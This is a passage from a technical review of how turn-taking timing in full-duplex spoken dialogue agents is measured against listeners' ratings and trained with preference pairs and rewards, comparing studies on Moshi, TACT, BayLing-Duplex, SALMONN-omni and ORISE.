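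A leaderboard uses average scores, but a reward applies to single responses. With a clip-level correlation of 0.40, the judges' scores account for only about 16% of the variation in the human ratings, so a reward based on comparing two responses would often reinforce the one that people liked less. Part of the problem is that single clips are hard to judge, as the two human raters also disagreed about many of them.

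The ranking of systems is also less reliable than 0.81 suggests, because it is based on seven systems whose human ratings ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3.2 out of 5. The three best were all versions of the researchers' own system, with human ratings of 3.20, 3.09 and 3.01. The judges gave their highest score to the version that people rated lowest of the three. Developers who compare successive versions of one agent have the harder task of ranking similar systems.

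Random errors in a judge's scores slow training but don't necessarily ruin it, because they tend to cancel out over many thousands of responses. Consistent bias is more harmful. If a judge scores talkative agents slightly too high, for example, every update pushes the agent to talk more, and more data doesn't help. A correlation can't show how much of a judge's error is random and how much is bias.

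Judgments of speech timing may be less noisy than judgments of gestures. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of individual responses from one agent with people's judgments. The rank correlation was 0.72 for backchannel timing and 0.64 for interruption timing. The paper suggests that backchannels are easier to judge because they depend on local cues such as brief pauses. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 50 samples of each behaviour.

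Developers can also limit the judge's task. In TACT, Shamsaie and Modarressi use a language model only to help label the speaker's intent, and assess the timing with a formula. The model can still misread the intent, but it doesn't have to estimate whether a reply came 0.3 seconds too late.

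## How timing scores compare with listeners' ratings

A timing score is only useful if people would broadly agree with it, whether it comes from a fixed rule, a trained scorer or a judge model. To check this, researchers can ask participants, who talk to the agent and then rate it, or overhearers, who listen to recordings of other people's conversations. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to virtual characters that replied after different delays. In *Neural Generation of Dialogue Response Timings*, Roddy and Harte (2020) played overhearers the same reply with different timings. In *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2026) used overhearers' ratings of several thousand whole conversations.

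| Study | Raters | Role | Material | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslych and colleagues | 54 | took part | nine characters each | agreement with six statements, five-point scale |
| Roddy and Harte | 25 | overheard | 16 exchanges | which of two timings is the real one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 per pair | overheard | 150 pairs of clips | which clip has more natural turn-taking |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | 5 | overheard | 1,280 episodes | scale not stated |
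| Xu and colleagues | at least 5 per recording | overheard | 6,579 synthetic and 490 full-duplex conversations | naturalness, 1 to 5 |
| DuplexGen, by Kim and colleagues | 3 per dialogue | overheard | 25 dialogues per role and agent | how natural the timing is for the role, 1 to 5 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who overhear a conversation, and they may judge it differently from the participants. Someone who needs an answer feels a delay that a bystander may barely notice. Maslych and colleagues cite research on customer-support text chats in which observers tolerated slow replies as long as each reply followed from what came before.

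### Reply delay

Response latency, the usual measure, counts a faster reply as a better one. Maslych and colleagues tested this assumption over long delays. Each participant visited a shop, a hotel and a museum in virtual reality and talked to nine characters that used a language model. The characters replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. While the participant waited, the character did nothing, showed a loading symbol with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Each participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and waiting behaviour.

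The table shows how much of the variation in each rating the delay explained, leaving out variation due to the other factors in the experiment. The last column covers the characters that did nothing while the participant waited.

| Rating | Variation explained by delay | Delays with significantly different ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Replied quickly | 42% | all three |
| Good impression | 13% | 1.5 s and 6.5 s |
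| Engagement | 11% | 1.5 s and 6.5 s; 4.0 s and 6.5 s |
| Willingness to talk again | 7% | 1.5 s and 6.5 s |
| Competence | 7% | 1.5 s and 6.5 s |
| Discomfort | 2% | 1.5 s and 6.5 s |

Latency is a good guide to whether people think an agent is quick, but a much weaker one to whether they like it. Cutting the delay from 4.0 to 1.5 seconds made no significant difference to any rating except perceived speed. However, delay did seem to affect which character the 54 participants chose as their favourite. Thirty-one chose one that had replied after 1.5 seconds, 12 chose one with a 4.0-second delay and 11 chose one with a 6.5-second delay.

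Spoken fillers made the 4.0- and 6.5-second delays seem shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings at any given delay. If latency were measured to the agent's first sound, a filler such as "Hmm, let's see" would count as the reply, and the score would leave out most of the delay. The type of filler explained only 8% of the variation in participants' perceived speed, far less than the delay did.

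Because the study's shortest delay was 1.5 seconds, its results can't show whether a reply after 0.3 seconds is better than one after 0.8, the kind of difference that separates many full-duplex agents. Participants also used a button to control the microphone, so the characters didn't have to detect when someone had finished speaking.

Roddy and Harte tested much smaller differences. They took 16 exchanges from recorded telephone calls, half with a backchannel as the reply and half with an unwelcome answer, such as a refusal. The real replies all came unusually early, at least 72 milliseconds before the previous turn ended, or unusually late, at least 367 milliseconds after it. For each exchange, they made one version with the opposite timing and another with the most common timing in the calls, a gap of 157 milliseconds. Listeners heard the real version and one of the altered ones, then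 chose which they thought was real.

| Real timing compared with | Size of the change | Exchanges with a significant preference | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite timing | at least 0.68 s | 10 of 16 | real in all 10 |
| Most common timing | at least 0.21 s | 6 of 16 | real in 3, most common in 3 |

Listeners could often tell when a reply was misplaced by more than half a second, and sometimes the later reply was the right one. A score that always favours the faster reply would get those cases wrong. With smaller changes, listeners showed no clear preference in most exchanges, but the test would have missed a modest preference because at least 18 of the 25 listeners had to agree for a result to be significant. *Enabling Conversational Behavior Reasoning Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech* (2025) argues that an agent can sound mechanical if its timing is off by a few hundred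 milliseconds. Roddy and Harte's results suggest this is true in some contexts but not in most.

The second comparison is also a problem for scores that treat one person's timing as correct, such as the error measure used by Fukuda and colleagues. In three of the exchanges, listeners thought a different timing sounded more realistic than the one the person had used. But they were judging realism, and might have answered differently if asked which version they liked.

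Roddy and Harte also built a model that predicts reply timing from the words and sound of the conversation. In the six exchanges where listeners clearly preferred one timing, the model's predictions tended towards that timing. This supports scoring timing in context, but six exchanges are very few, and the listeners did not hear the model's own timings.

Timing scores differ most clearly from listeners' ratings when replies start too early. Such replies get the best possible latency score in Full-Duplex-Bench, but Zhang and colleagues' listeners usually preferred the original clip to one with an early reply. There is less evidence about replies that are prompt but not early. Maslych and colleagues cite studies of text chatbots in which users preferred a short delay to an instant answer because the delay seemed more realistic, but this may not apply to speech.

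Shamsaie and Modarressi report a rank correlation of 0.39 between latency and human judgments. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, they would rank two randomly chosen combinations of system and condition in the same order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with human judgments would be about 66% for the combined Full-Duplex-Bench measures and about 81% for TACT, Shamsaie and Modarressi's own score.

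### Silence during the user's pauses

The takeover rate is best when the agent stays silent in every pause. Human judgments support staying silent when the speaker clearly intends to go on. TACT bases its figures for the chance of no response on annotators' ratings of how acceptable silence would be, which averaged 90% when the speaker was holding the floor. Full-Duplex-Bench uses pauses after which the speaker continued, so most of them are probably of this kind.

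An agent that never responds has a perfect takeover rate in pauses but scores 0.42 on TACT's pause-handling episodes, compared with 0.84 for people. Presumably, some of those pauses invite a backchannel or a little help, which a person would give.

Overhearers seem fairly tolerant of an agent that speaks in a pause. When Zhang and colleagues inserted another speaker's turn into a pause, listeners preferred the original in only 66% of individual judgments, the lowest figure for their five edits. An overhearer may not realise that the first speaker had more to say, particularly if the inserted turn sounds like a sensible reply. Someone talking to the agent would know they hadn't finished, so they might object more strongly. Most participants in Skantze and Irfan's robot study preferred the version that interrupted less, but that version also answered faster, so the study doesn't isolate the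 effect of interruptions.

People also differ in how long they pause, and the takeover rate does not account for this difference. A pause of 0.8 seconds might be normal for one speaker and a sign that another has finished. In 38% of TACT's episodes, the speaker's intent was unclear from the conversation so far, and information about the speaker's usual habits resolved more than half of those cases. When Shamsaie and Modarressi removed that information from the score, the score's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.81 to 0.71.

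None of these studies compares takeover rates in pauses alone with listeners' ratings of the same agents. The 0.46 correlation is for the Full-Duplex-Bench measures of all the behaviours combined, so the correlation for pause handling alone could be higher or lower.

### The number and placement of backchannels

Listeners don't always prefer more frequent backchannels, though Full-Duplex-Bench treats them as better. When Zhang and colleagues added backchannels to clips, listeners usually preferred the originals and rated the edited clips 0.59 points lower for naturalness on a five-point scale. They noticed no more audio artefacts in the edited clips than in the originals, so editing faults are unlikely to explain the lower ratings.

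The edits changed the placement of backchannels as well as their number, since the researchers added sounds where the real listener had chosen to say nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that fewer backchannels are always better. An agent that almost never backchannels might well improve by adding a few. A frequency score can't distinguish these cases because it has no upper limit.

The benchmark's other measure is based on where people responded, which is a more sensible target but doesn't show which responses other people liked. TACT's annotators considered silence acceptable 45% of the time even when the speaker seemed to invite a backchannel or help, so an agent could miss many of the moments when people often respond without annoying anyone.

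How long the agent speaks matters too. In TACT, people's responses to such an invitation lasted a median of 1.1 seconds, while the systems' lasted 8.4 seconds. A response that long is no longer a backchannel, even if it is well placed. The takeover rate would count it as an error that a measure of placement alone would miss.

None of the studies above directly compares the placement score with listeners' ratings. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is enough to reject frequency as a goal in itself, but it doesn't show how closely an agent should copy human placement.

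### Giving way to interruptions

Benchmarks usually give higher scores to agents that stop quickly when the user interrupts and then answer promptly. The evidence from human listeners is weakest for this kind of score. None of the studies in the table reports ratings of the same interruption at different stop latencies.

In the recordings studied by Soltani and Boulianne, and in those studied by Jiang and colleagues, people reacted to interruptions more slowly than the benchmarks reward. People may tolerate this delay from one another but want a machine to stop at once, so the recordings don't show how quickly an agent should react.

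TACT offers some indirect evidence that raters care where an overlap happens as well as how long it lasts. Without its leniency towards overlap near the end of a turn, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.81 to 0.74. But the ratings cover all of TACT's behaviours, and the paper gives no separate correlation for interruptions, which account for 1,984 episodes in the full benchmark.

The human ratings that Lin and colleagues collected for Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 also cover overall fluency, not how quickly the agent stops. In a direct test, participants would interrupt agents that stop after different delays, say 0.2, 0.6 or 1.5 seconds, and rate each one. Low stop latency is a reasonable engineering goal, but we won't know whether people prefer it until someone runs such a test.

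### Predicting the naturalness of a whole conversation

Instead of scoring each behaviour, a program can predict the rating people would give the whole conversation. NISQA and UTMOSv2 already predict quality ratings for single utterances, and Xu and colleagues tested whether they also work for conversations.

The main collection contains 6,579 conversations in synthetic speech, averaging 49 seconds. The other contains 490 recordings of people at Meta talking to Meta's own full-duplex model, averaging 41 seconds. At least five people rated each recording from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from human speech). Some ratings covered the whole conversation and others only the agent, but raters always heard both sides.

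The researchers split each recording into utterances, ran the programs on each one, and summarised the results as an average, minimum, maximum or median. The correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.26 to 0.31.

| Predictor | Synthetic, whole conversation | Synthetic, agent only | Full-duplex, agent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA, average utterance | −0.18 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| NISQA, lowest utterance | −0.13 | −0.15 | 0.24 |
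| UTMOSv2, average utterance | −0.19 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| UTMOSv2, lowest utterance | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| Xu and colleagues, agent's channel | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Xu and colleagues, both channels | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

On the synthetic conversations, the programs gave higher scores to speech that people found less natural. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs rate formal speech highly, while people expect conversation to sound casual. One badly distorted utterance would lower both the program's lowest score and the human rating, which probably explains the 0.31 on the full-duplex recordings. Both programs score each utterance alone, so neither receives any information about the timing between speakers.

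The researchers trained their own predictor directly on ratings of conversations. It uses part of Whisper, a speech recognition model, to convert each channel into numerical features. It averages the features over 30-second segments, combines the two channels, and passes the result to a small network that estimates the rating. On new synthetic conversations, adding the user's channel improved the predictions for both kinds of rating.

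The full-duplex recordings are the harder test because the predictor was trained only on synthetic ones. Its best correlation with listeners' ratings of them was 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings. With 490 recordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.44, so the predictor's lead over UTMOSv2, which reached 0.31, could be due to chance.

That best result came from the version that receives only the agent's channel. It has no record of when the user stopped talking, so it can't distinguish a prompt reply from a late one or detect an interruption. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two-channel version did worse because the users in its training data had synthetic voices. On the full-duplex recordings, a version that received the two voices mixed together scored 0.34, compared with 0.29 for separate channels, although they conclude that separating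 the channels helps on both collections.

Adding 5,000 hours of synthetic conversations raised the two-channel result from 0.29 to 0.36. Each conversation imitated the voices in a rated recording and was given that recording's rating. The words were different, so the rating could be accurate about the voice and speaking style but hardly about the timing of particular replies. The predictor may be useful for judging how human an agent sounds overall, but there is little evidence that it measures turn-taking.

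### The same timing in different roles

Ratings also depend on the agent's role. In the DuplexGen listening test, raters learned the role, read the script, heard the dialogue, and rated how natural and appropriate the turn-taking was for that role. PersonaPlex played the user, so the raters listened to two machines talking to each other. The last column gives the ratings for PersonaPlex after training on synthetic dialogues designed for each role.

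| Agent's role | Moshi | PersonaPlex | PersonaPlex trained for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 3.09 | 3.37 | 3.75 |
| Planning | 3.59 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| Interview | 3.68 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Negotiation | 3.46 | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| Persuasion | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.75 |
| Social chat | 3.46 | 3.57 | 3.69 |
| Average | 3.48 | 3.56 | 3.69 |

Raters scored Moshi 0.59 points higher as an interviewer than as a teacher, well beyond the margin of error. Yet in a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that how often Moshi took the floor or backchannelled varied little between roles. Raters therefore seem to have accepted similar behaviour in one role and disliked it in another. A takeover rate or backchannel count would not reflect this difference, because neither depends on the role.

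Another possible explanation is that Moshi was a poor teacher. GPT-4.1 rated Moshi's instruction following at 1.44 out of 5 for teaching and 3.96 for interviews, and raters may have found it hard to judge timing separately from content. Planning is a counterexample, since Moshi followed instructions about as badly there (1.40) but got 3.59 for turn-taking.

DuplexGen's annotators also wanted different timing in competitive and cooperative conversations, but their instructions may have encouraged this. The worked examples showed a backchannel in a cooperative conversation and an interruption in a competitive one, explaining that interrupting would make the AI seem proactive and engaged. They also included an interruption in a cooperative conversation, so the guidance wasn't entirely one-sided. But the differences between the two kinds of conversation were only about five percentage points,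 so the examples could account for some of them.

### How much raters agree

No score can match human ratings perfectly if the ratings themselves are inconsistent. The limit depends on how many people rate each clip. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, their errors are independent and *k* people rate each clip, the highest correlation that any score can be expected to reach with their average is

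$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The table applies this to five raters, the minimum in Xu and colleagues' study.

| Correlation between two raters | Highest correlation with the average of five |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |

Xu and colleagues don't report how well their raters agreed, so it is unclear how much their best result, 0.57, could be improved. It would be almost perfect if the raters correlated at only 0.1, but if they correlated at 0.5, the predictor would capture about 39% of the variation that it could.

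Some disagreement comes from how people use a scale. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a study of text conversations, had three people rate the naturalness of each of 421 user turns. The majority called 82% of the turns natural, but agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.06, where 1 is perfect. One rater called 12% of the turns natural and another called all of them natural. The raters seem to have had very different standards for what counts as natural. The paper attributes the disagreement to fine differences in grading, but agreement was calculated after the grades had been reduced to natural or not.

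Asking listeners to compare two clips avoids the problem of some raters being stricter than others, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same clip. Listeners can still disagree, though. Zhang and colleagues' listeners chose the original 70% of the time. If every pair had been equally difficult, two listeners would have made the same choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

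Random variation also affects listeners' ratings. In the DuplexGen test, the published margins of error imply that individual ratings varied by about one point, partly because some dialogues were better than others. The role-trained agent led the original PersonaPlex by 0.13 points. If that were the true difference, the role-trained agent would get the higher of two single ratings only about 54% of the time, ignoring ties. Detecting the difference required the test's 450 ratings of each agent.

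Listeners may also disagree because they want different things. One may enjoy frequent backchannels that another finds distracting, and collecting more ratings would measure that division more accurately without removing it. Researchers could separate differences in taste from noise by having the same people judge the same clips again. If listeners split 60 to 40 and nearly all repeated their original choices, the disagreement would reflect taste, but if many switched, most of it would be noise. None of the studies in the table reports such a test.

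Averaging ratings for each system can partly resolve disagreement between raters. In Wang, Yu and colleagues' study of animated agents, the two human raters agreed almost perfectly about whole systems and differed mainly on individual clips. But two people are too few to show how much users' tastes vary, and they rated gestures, not speech.

Annotators seem to agree more when the question is narrower. TACT's annotators marked the range of times at which a response would be acceptable, and their agreement was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the speaker's intent. Marking a range allows for several equally good timings, but knowing how the conversation continued may also have helped the annotators agree.

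## Turning timing judgments into preference pairs

DPO needs labelled pairs of comparable responses. In a text chat, both responses begin after the same user message, but a full-duplex conversation has no such boundary. Moshi, for example, produces output every 80 milliseconds, and that output can be silence. Developers therefore have to choose where a response begins. They also need far more labels than listeners could easily supply. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that suitable recordings are scarce and that developers all rely on some form of automatic labelling.

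### Making and labelling one pair

To make a preference pair, developers cut a recording at a chosen moment and compare two responses that share the same context, which is everything before the cut. A response is whatever the agent's channel contains after the cut, including silence. One response often comes from the recording. Developers can make the other by moving the agent's speech earlier or later, or by writing new words and synthesising them. They then use a rule or a judge model to choose the better response.

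In the invented example below, the user pauses for a second in the middle of a request, and the cut is at 2.3 seconds.

| Time (s) | User | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.9 | "Find me a train to Leeds" | silence | silence |
| 1.9–2.3 | silence | silence | silence |
| 2.3–2.9 | silence | "Sure, let me" | silence |
| 2.9–3.9 | "that gets in before noon" | "look that up" | silence |
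| 3.9–4.2 | silence | silence | silence |
| 4.2–5.8 | silence | silence | "Sure, let me look that up" |

Both responses use the same words, so the label depends only on timing. VAD detects user speech from 0.0 to 1.9 seconds and from 2.9 to 3.9 seconds. Suppose that, under the labelling rule, a turn ends at any silence longer than a set threshold, a reply before the end of the turn is an interruption, and a reply more than two seconds after the end is late.

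| Threshold | User's turn ends | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 3.9 s | interrupts | replies after 0.3 s | B |
| 0.5 s | 1.9 s | replies after 0.4 s | replies after 2.3 s, too late | A |

The user would surely want B, but the half-second threshold reverses the label, and DPO would then train the agent to cut in. At the start of training, a reversed label changes the agent's behavior as much as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. If 20% of otherwise similar pairs had reversed labels, they would cancel out another 20%, leaving 60% of the intended effect. Most of the errors would also involve people who pause for longer, so the agent could learn to interrupt them in particular.

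A longer threshold causes a different error. Suppose a user asks "When do you close?", the agent says nothing, and 1.2 seconds later the user says "Hello? Are you still there?" A threshold of 1.5 seconds joins the two remarks into one turn, so a prompt answer to the question would count as an interruption. The rule would then rank an agent that waited until the user complained above one that answered promptly. For human recordings, Fukuda and colleagues call a silence a pause if the same person speaks next. That rule would cause the same error here, because the user spoke next only because the agent had failed to answer.

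A judge that accounts for the meaning of the words could avoid both errors, but it might also need information about the agent's role. Kim and colleagues argue in the DuplexGen paper that the right response to an unfinished sentence can depend on that role.

### Pairs from real conversations

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) built a large set of preference pairs from people's conversations with Moshi. They transcribed the conversations with a timestamp for every word, then deleted the users' audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text language model, rated Moshi's turns from 0 to 4 on seven qualities. Two of these concerned timing, namely whether Moshi had talked over the user and whether it had failed to answer. The researchers also used a program to detect these two faults, because a language model can't always judge timestamps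 reliably. They don't give the program's thresholds, so it is hard to tell how many labels might be reversed.

The type of fault determined how they made the preferred response:

- If the content was wrong or unhelpful, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply.
- If Moshi had interrupted, the preferred response began after the user finished. It kept Moshi's words if they were adequate.
- If Moshi had not answered, Mistral Large 2 wrote an answer to follow the user's remark.

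A speech synthesiser then recreated the user's side with each word at its original time. This preserved the pauses but lost some of the intonation that can show whether a speaker has finished.

The set contains 154,301 pairs with different contexts. About 57% have only a timing fault, 20% only a content fault and 23% both. Among the pairs with only a timing fault, Moshi failed to answer in 82% and interrupted in 18%.

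Moshi produces a stream of text alongside its speech, with blanks to keep the words aligned with the sound. A later reply has more blanks before it, so the text stream contains timing as well as words. Wu and colleagues trained Moshi on the probabilities of this stream alone. When they included the audio as well, accuracy on spoken questions was about 35%, below the 36.1% that Moshi scored before training. They also divided each response's contribution to the DPO loss by its length:

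$$L = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\beta}{n_+}\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \frac{\beta}{n_-}\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, and the other symbols are the same as in ordinary DPO.

The table shows the results of training Moshi on different kinds of pairs. The last column is the number of words Moshi produced before reaching 20 blanks, which indicates how much it talked.

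| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Question accuracy | Safety score | Words before 20 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Failures to answer only | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Both timing faults | 88,400 | 39.6% | 76.6% | 87.0 |
| All pairs | 154,301 | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
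| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

The pairs about failures to answer improved accuracy and safety far more than the pairs about content did. This may be partly because there were more than twice as many of them, and partly because they didn't isolate timing. The preferred response contained an answer written by Mistral Large 2, while the rejected one was a long silence, so Moshi could learn what to say as well as when to say it.

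These pairs also made Moshi talk much more, which Wu and colleagues call a "runaway" speech rate. They say adding the interruption pairs moderated it, but the rate fell only from 88.5 to 87.0. Changing the proportions had a larger effect. Going by the published percentages, the final mix kept about as many interruption pairs as the full set but only roughly an eighth of the pairs about failures to answer. When people talked to the trained model, the researchers also applied a multiplier of 2 to the blanks, presumably to make it quieter.

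For the human evaluation, speakers talked to each version of Moshi for a total of four hours, in conversations lasting from 30 seconds to more than two minutes. Other people then rated transcripts of 99 conversations per version for coherence and flow, engagement, and helpfulness. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher on all three. It remained more engaging in longer conversations, but the other results were mixed. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the pairs correct the first fault in a conversation.

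None of these tests directly measures whether Moshi's timing improved. The raters had timestamps but didn't hear the conversations, and the paper reports neither how often Moshi interrupted nor how long it took to reply. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures didn't always reflect what it was like to talk to the model, which sometimes made noises during silences. They also found that performance could peak after about 30% of the training data and then decline.

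### Pairs that differ only in timing

A cleaner method keeps the agent's words the same in both responses. *BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) does this with synthetic conversations. When the user finishes a turn, the preferred response starts after 0.8 seconds and the rejected one after 2 to 5 seconds. When the user interrupts, the agent stops after 0.8 to 2 seconds in the preferred response and after 3 to 5 seconds in the rejected one. The researchers placed every utterance themselves, so they don't need a rule to find the end of the user's turn.

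They first trained the model to imitate the preferred examples, then ran 200 steps of DPO while continuing some of the imitation training. They tested the model on 199 spoken questions and 199 interruptions.

| Measure (better direction) | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Replies within 3 s (high) | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Stops within 2 s of an interruption (high) | 91.4% | 100% |
| Average stop latency (low) | 1.51 s | 1.10 s |
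| GPT-4o's rating of replies, 1–5 (high) | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o's rating of replies after interruptions, 1–5 (high) | 2.95 | 3.27 |

The improvement in replying on time amounts to only six questions, but the improvement in stopping is clearer. Ratings of the replies also rose, so training on timing did not seem to damage their content.

Stop latency also shows how DPO differs from imitation. The agent in the preferred examples takes an average of 1.4 seconds to stop. Imitation alone brought the model's latency to 1.51 seconds, and DPO lowered it to 1.10. Preference pairs train the model to stop sooner without setting a target latency, so it can end up faster than the preferred examples.

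This is a risk for replies, because all the rejected replies are late, so no pair teaches the model to wait while the user pauses. Fang and colleagues did not test pauses. Pairs like the Leeds example, with A as the rejected response, would teach the model to wait. Data that favour speed can make an agent worse at handling pauses even without DPO. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that adding a collection of telephone calls to a model's training data made it reply faster but handle pauses less well.

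The length of a model's time step also limits what it can learn from a preference pair. BayLing-Duplex works in blocks of 0.8 seconds, so it could learn little from two replies whose timing differs by 0.3 seconds.

### Interruptions and backchannels in SALMONN-omni

An agent that stops for every sound would do well on Fang and colleagues' interruption test. In *SALMONN-omni*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that after ordinary training, their full-duplex model stopped too readily when the user made a sound. To correct this, they applied DPO to examples of interruptions and backchannels. They don't explain how they built the preference pairs.

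They tested the model on four groups of 100 items. The model should stop for direct requests, such as "Please stop talking right now", and for questions related to the conversation. It should continue through backchannels and through the fourth group, a mixture of unrelated questions and silence. The table shows how many items in each group made the model stop. The numbers for the last two groups are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

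| Training | Direct requests (high) | Backchannels (low) | Related questions (high) | Unrelated questions or silence (low) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 93 | 44 | 99 | 14 | 0.86 |
| 10 steps | 7 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 20 steps | 45 | 4 | 78 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 30 steps | 88 | 17 | 97 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 40 steps | 92 | 18 | 98 | 12 | 0.90 |

After 40 steps, the model stopped for 18 backchannels, down from 44, and still followed nearly every direct request. It had therefore become better at telling backchannels from direct requests, not just less likely to stop. It hardly improved at separating related questions from unrelated ones, which it already did well.

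After 10 steps, the model almost never stopped for a backchannel, but it also ignored 93 of the 100 direct requests. The same drop in responsiveness occurred with smaller and larger training batches, and the model recovered each time. Yu and colleagues don't explain the drop. The model may have first learned to ignore all user speech because that is the quickest way to stop reacting to backchannels, while learning to tell them from interruptions takes longer. A developer who measured only false stops would have chosen the 10-step model.

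The training included only seven backchannel expressions, in synthetic speech, so the model might handle real users' backchannels less well. The results also don't include stop latency, so a model that stopped correctly but slowly could get the same score as one that stopped quickly.

### AI feedback on other qualities

Developers want to improve other qualities besides timing, and training for one can affect another. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) combined preference pairs for four qualities other than timing. They generated several responses to each turn in the Switchboard telephone calls and used automatic scorers to choose the better and worse ones.

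| Quality | How they chose the preferred response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | high score from a language model, little repetition | 51,100 |
| Sound quality | highest score from UTMOS | 32,000 |
| Intelligibility | a speech recogniser makes the fewest errors | 61,000 |
| Emotion | closest to the emotion in the human reply | 21,600 |

For the last three qualities, both responses in a pair had the same words, much as in Fang and colleagues' timing pairs.

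Each label applies to a whole response, but their full-duplex model generates speech in two-second blocks. They solved this by adding up the log-probabilities of the blocks:

$$\log \pi(y) = \sum_b \log \pi(y_b \mid h_b)$$

where *y_b* is the agent's output in block *b* and *h_b* is everything on both channels before it. The total goes into the ordinary DPO loss, so nobody has to decide whether half a sentence is good. The disadvantage for timing is that the label doesn't identify the block where the fault occurred. If one response starts late and also uses different words, the words may contribute far more to the total than the moment of starting.

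Most of the results are for a version of the model that takes turns instead of listening and speaking at once. In the second row below, each score comes from a model trained only for the quality being scored.

| Training | Content, 0–10 (high) | Sound quality (high) | Recognition errors (low) | Emotion rank (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One quality at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
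| All except emotion | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Training for one quality improved it each time. The paper doesn't report how each model scored on the other qualities, so the model with the best sound, for example, might have given worse answers. The model trained for content sometimes gave safe, generic replies such as "Yeah, I think that's true."

Combining all four sets of pairs improved content, sound and intelligibility, but made emotion worse than before any training, even though the mix included emotion pairs. Arora, Tian and colleagues suggest that the content scorer gave higher scores to bland replies, which left less room for emotion. The emotion pairs were also the smallest set, at 13% of the total. Timing could likewise get worse in a mix dominated by content pairs, even if the mix includes timing pairs.

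For the full-duplex version, the paper reports only measures of content. The language model's score rose from 5.95 to 6.00, and word overlap with the real human replies rose from 19.8 to 23.1. The model could have become slower to reply, or more likely to interrupt, without changing these results.

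## Rewards that trade response speed against interruption

DPO trains on pairs that developers made in advance, while online reinforcement learning scores new responses during training, so the examples change as the agent does. The simplest automatic rewards for timing encourage the agent to reply quickly and not talk over the user. An agent could achieve the first goal alone by speaking constantly, or the second alone by staying silent.

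### ORISE

Chen Chen, Ke Hu and colleagues presented ORISE, an early online method, in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models for Conversational Interactions* (COLM 2025). Arora, Tian and colleagues describe its rewards as simple rules that work on the audio and need no labelled data. The rules aim to improve turn-taking and responsiveness.

ORISE uses REINFORCE, a training algorithm from 1992. In its basic form, the algorithm changes the model's parameters θ after each response by

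$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$$

where *y* is the response, π(*y*) is its probability, *R* is its reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the response more likely, and α sets the size of the step. If the baseline is 0.5, a reward of 0.8 makes a response more likely and a reward of 0.4 makes it less likely, with a weight only a third as large. GRPO also compares rewards with an average, but it rescales the differences within each group.

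Like a preference label, a single reward for a whole response doesn't identify which moment was at fault. A model that works in 80-millisecond steps, as Moshi does, makes 250 decisions in 20 seconds. If it answers promptly but talks over the user at the end, a low reward discourages the prompt start along with the overlap. Prompt starts also occur in responses that earn high rewards, so the error tends to average out, but learning is slower. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism of ORISE.

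Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, report that ORISE achieved a better balance between handling interruptions and backchannels in noisy conditions. They object that it covers only some aspects of timing, and note that it uses synthetic dialogue or added noise, whereas they use human recordings. Their summary of ORISE contains no listener ratings, so it is evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but not that people preferred the result.

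### ASPIRin's two rules

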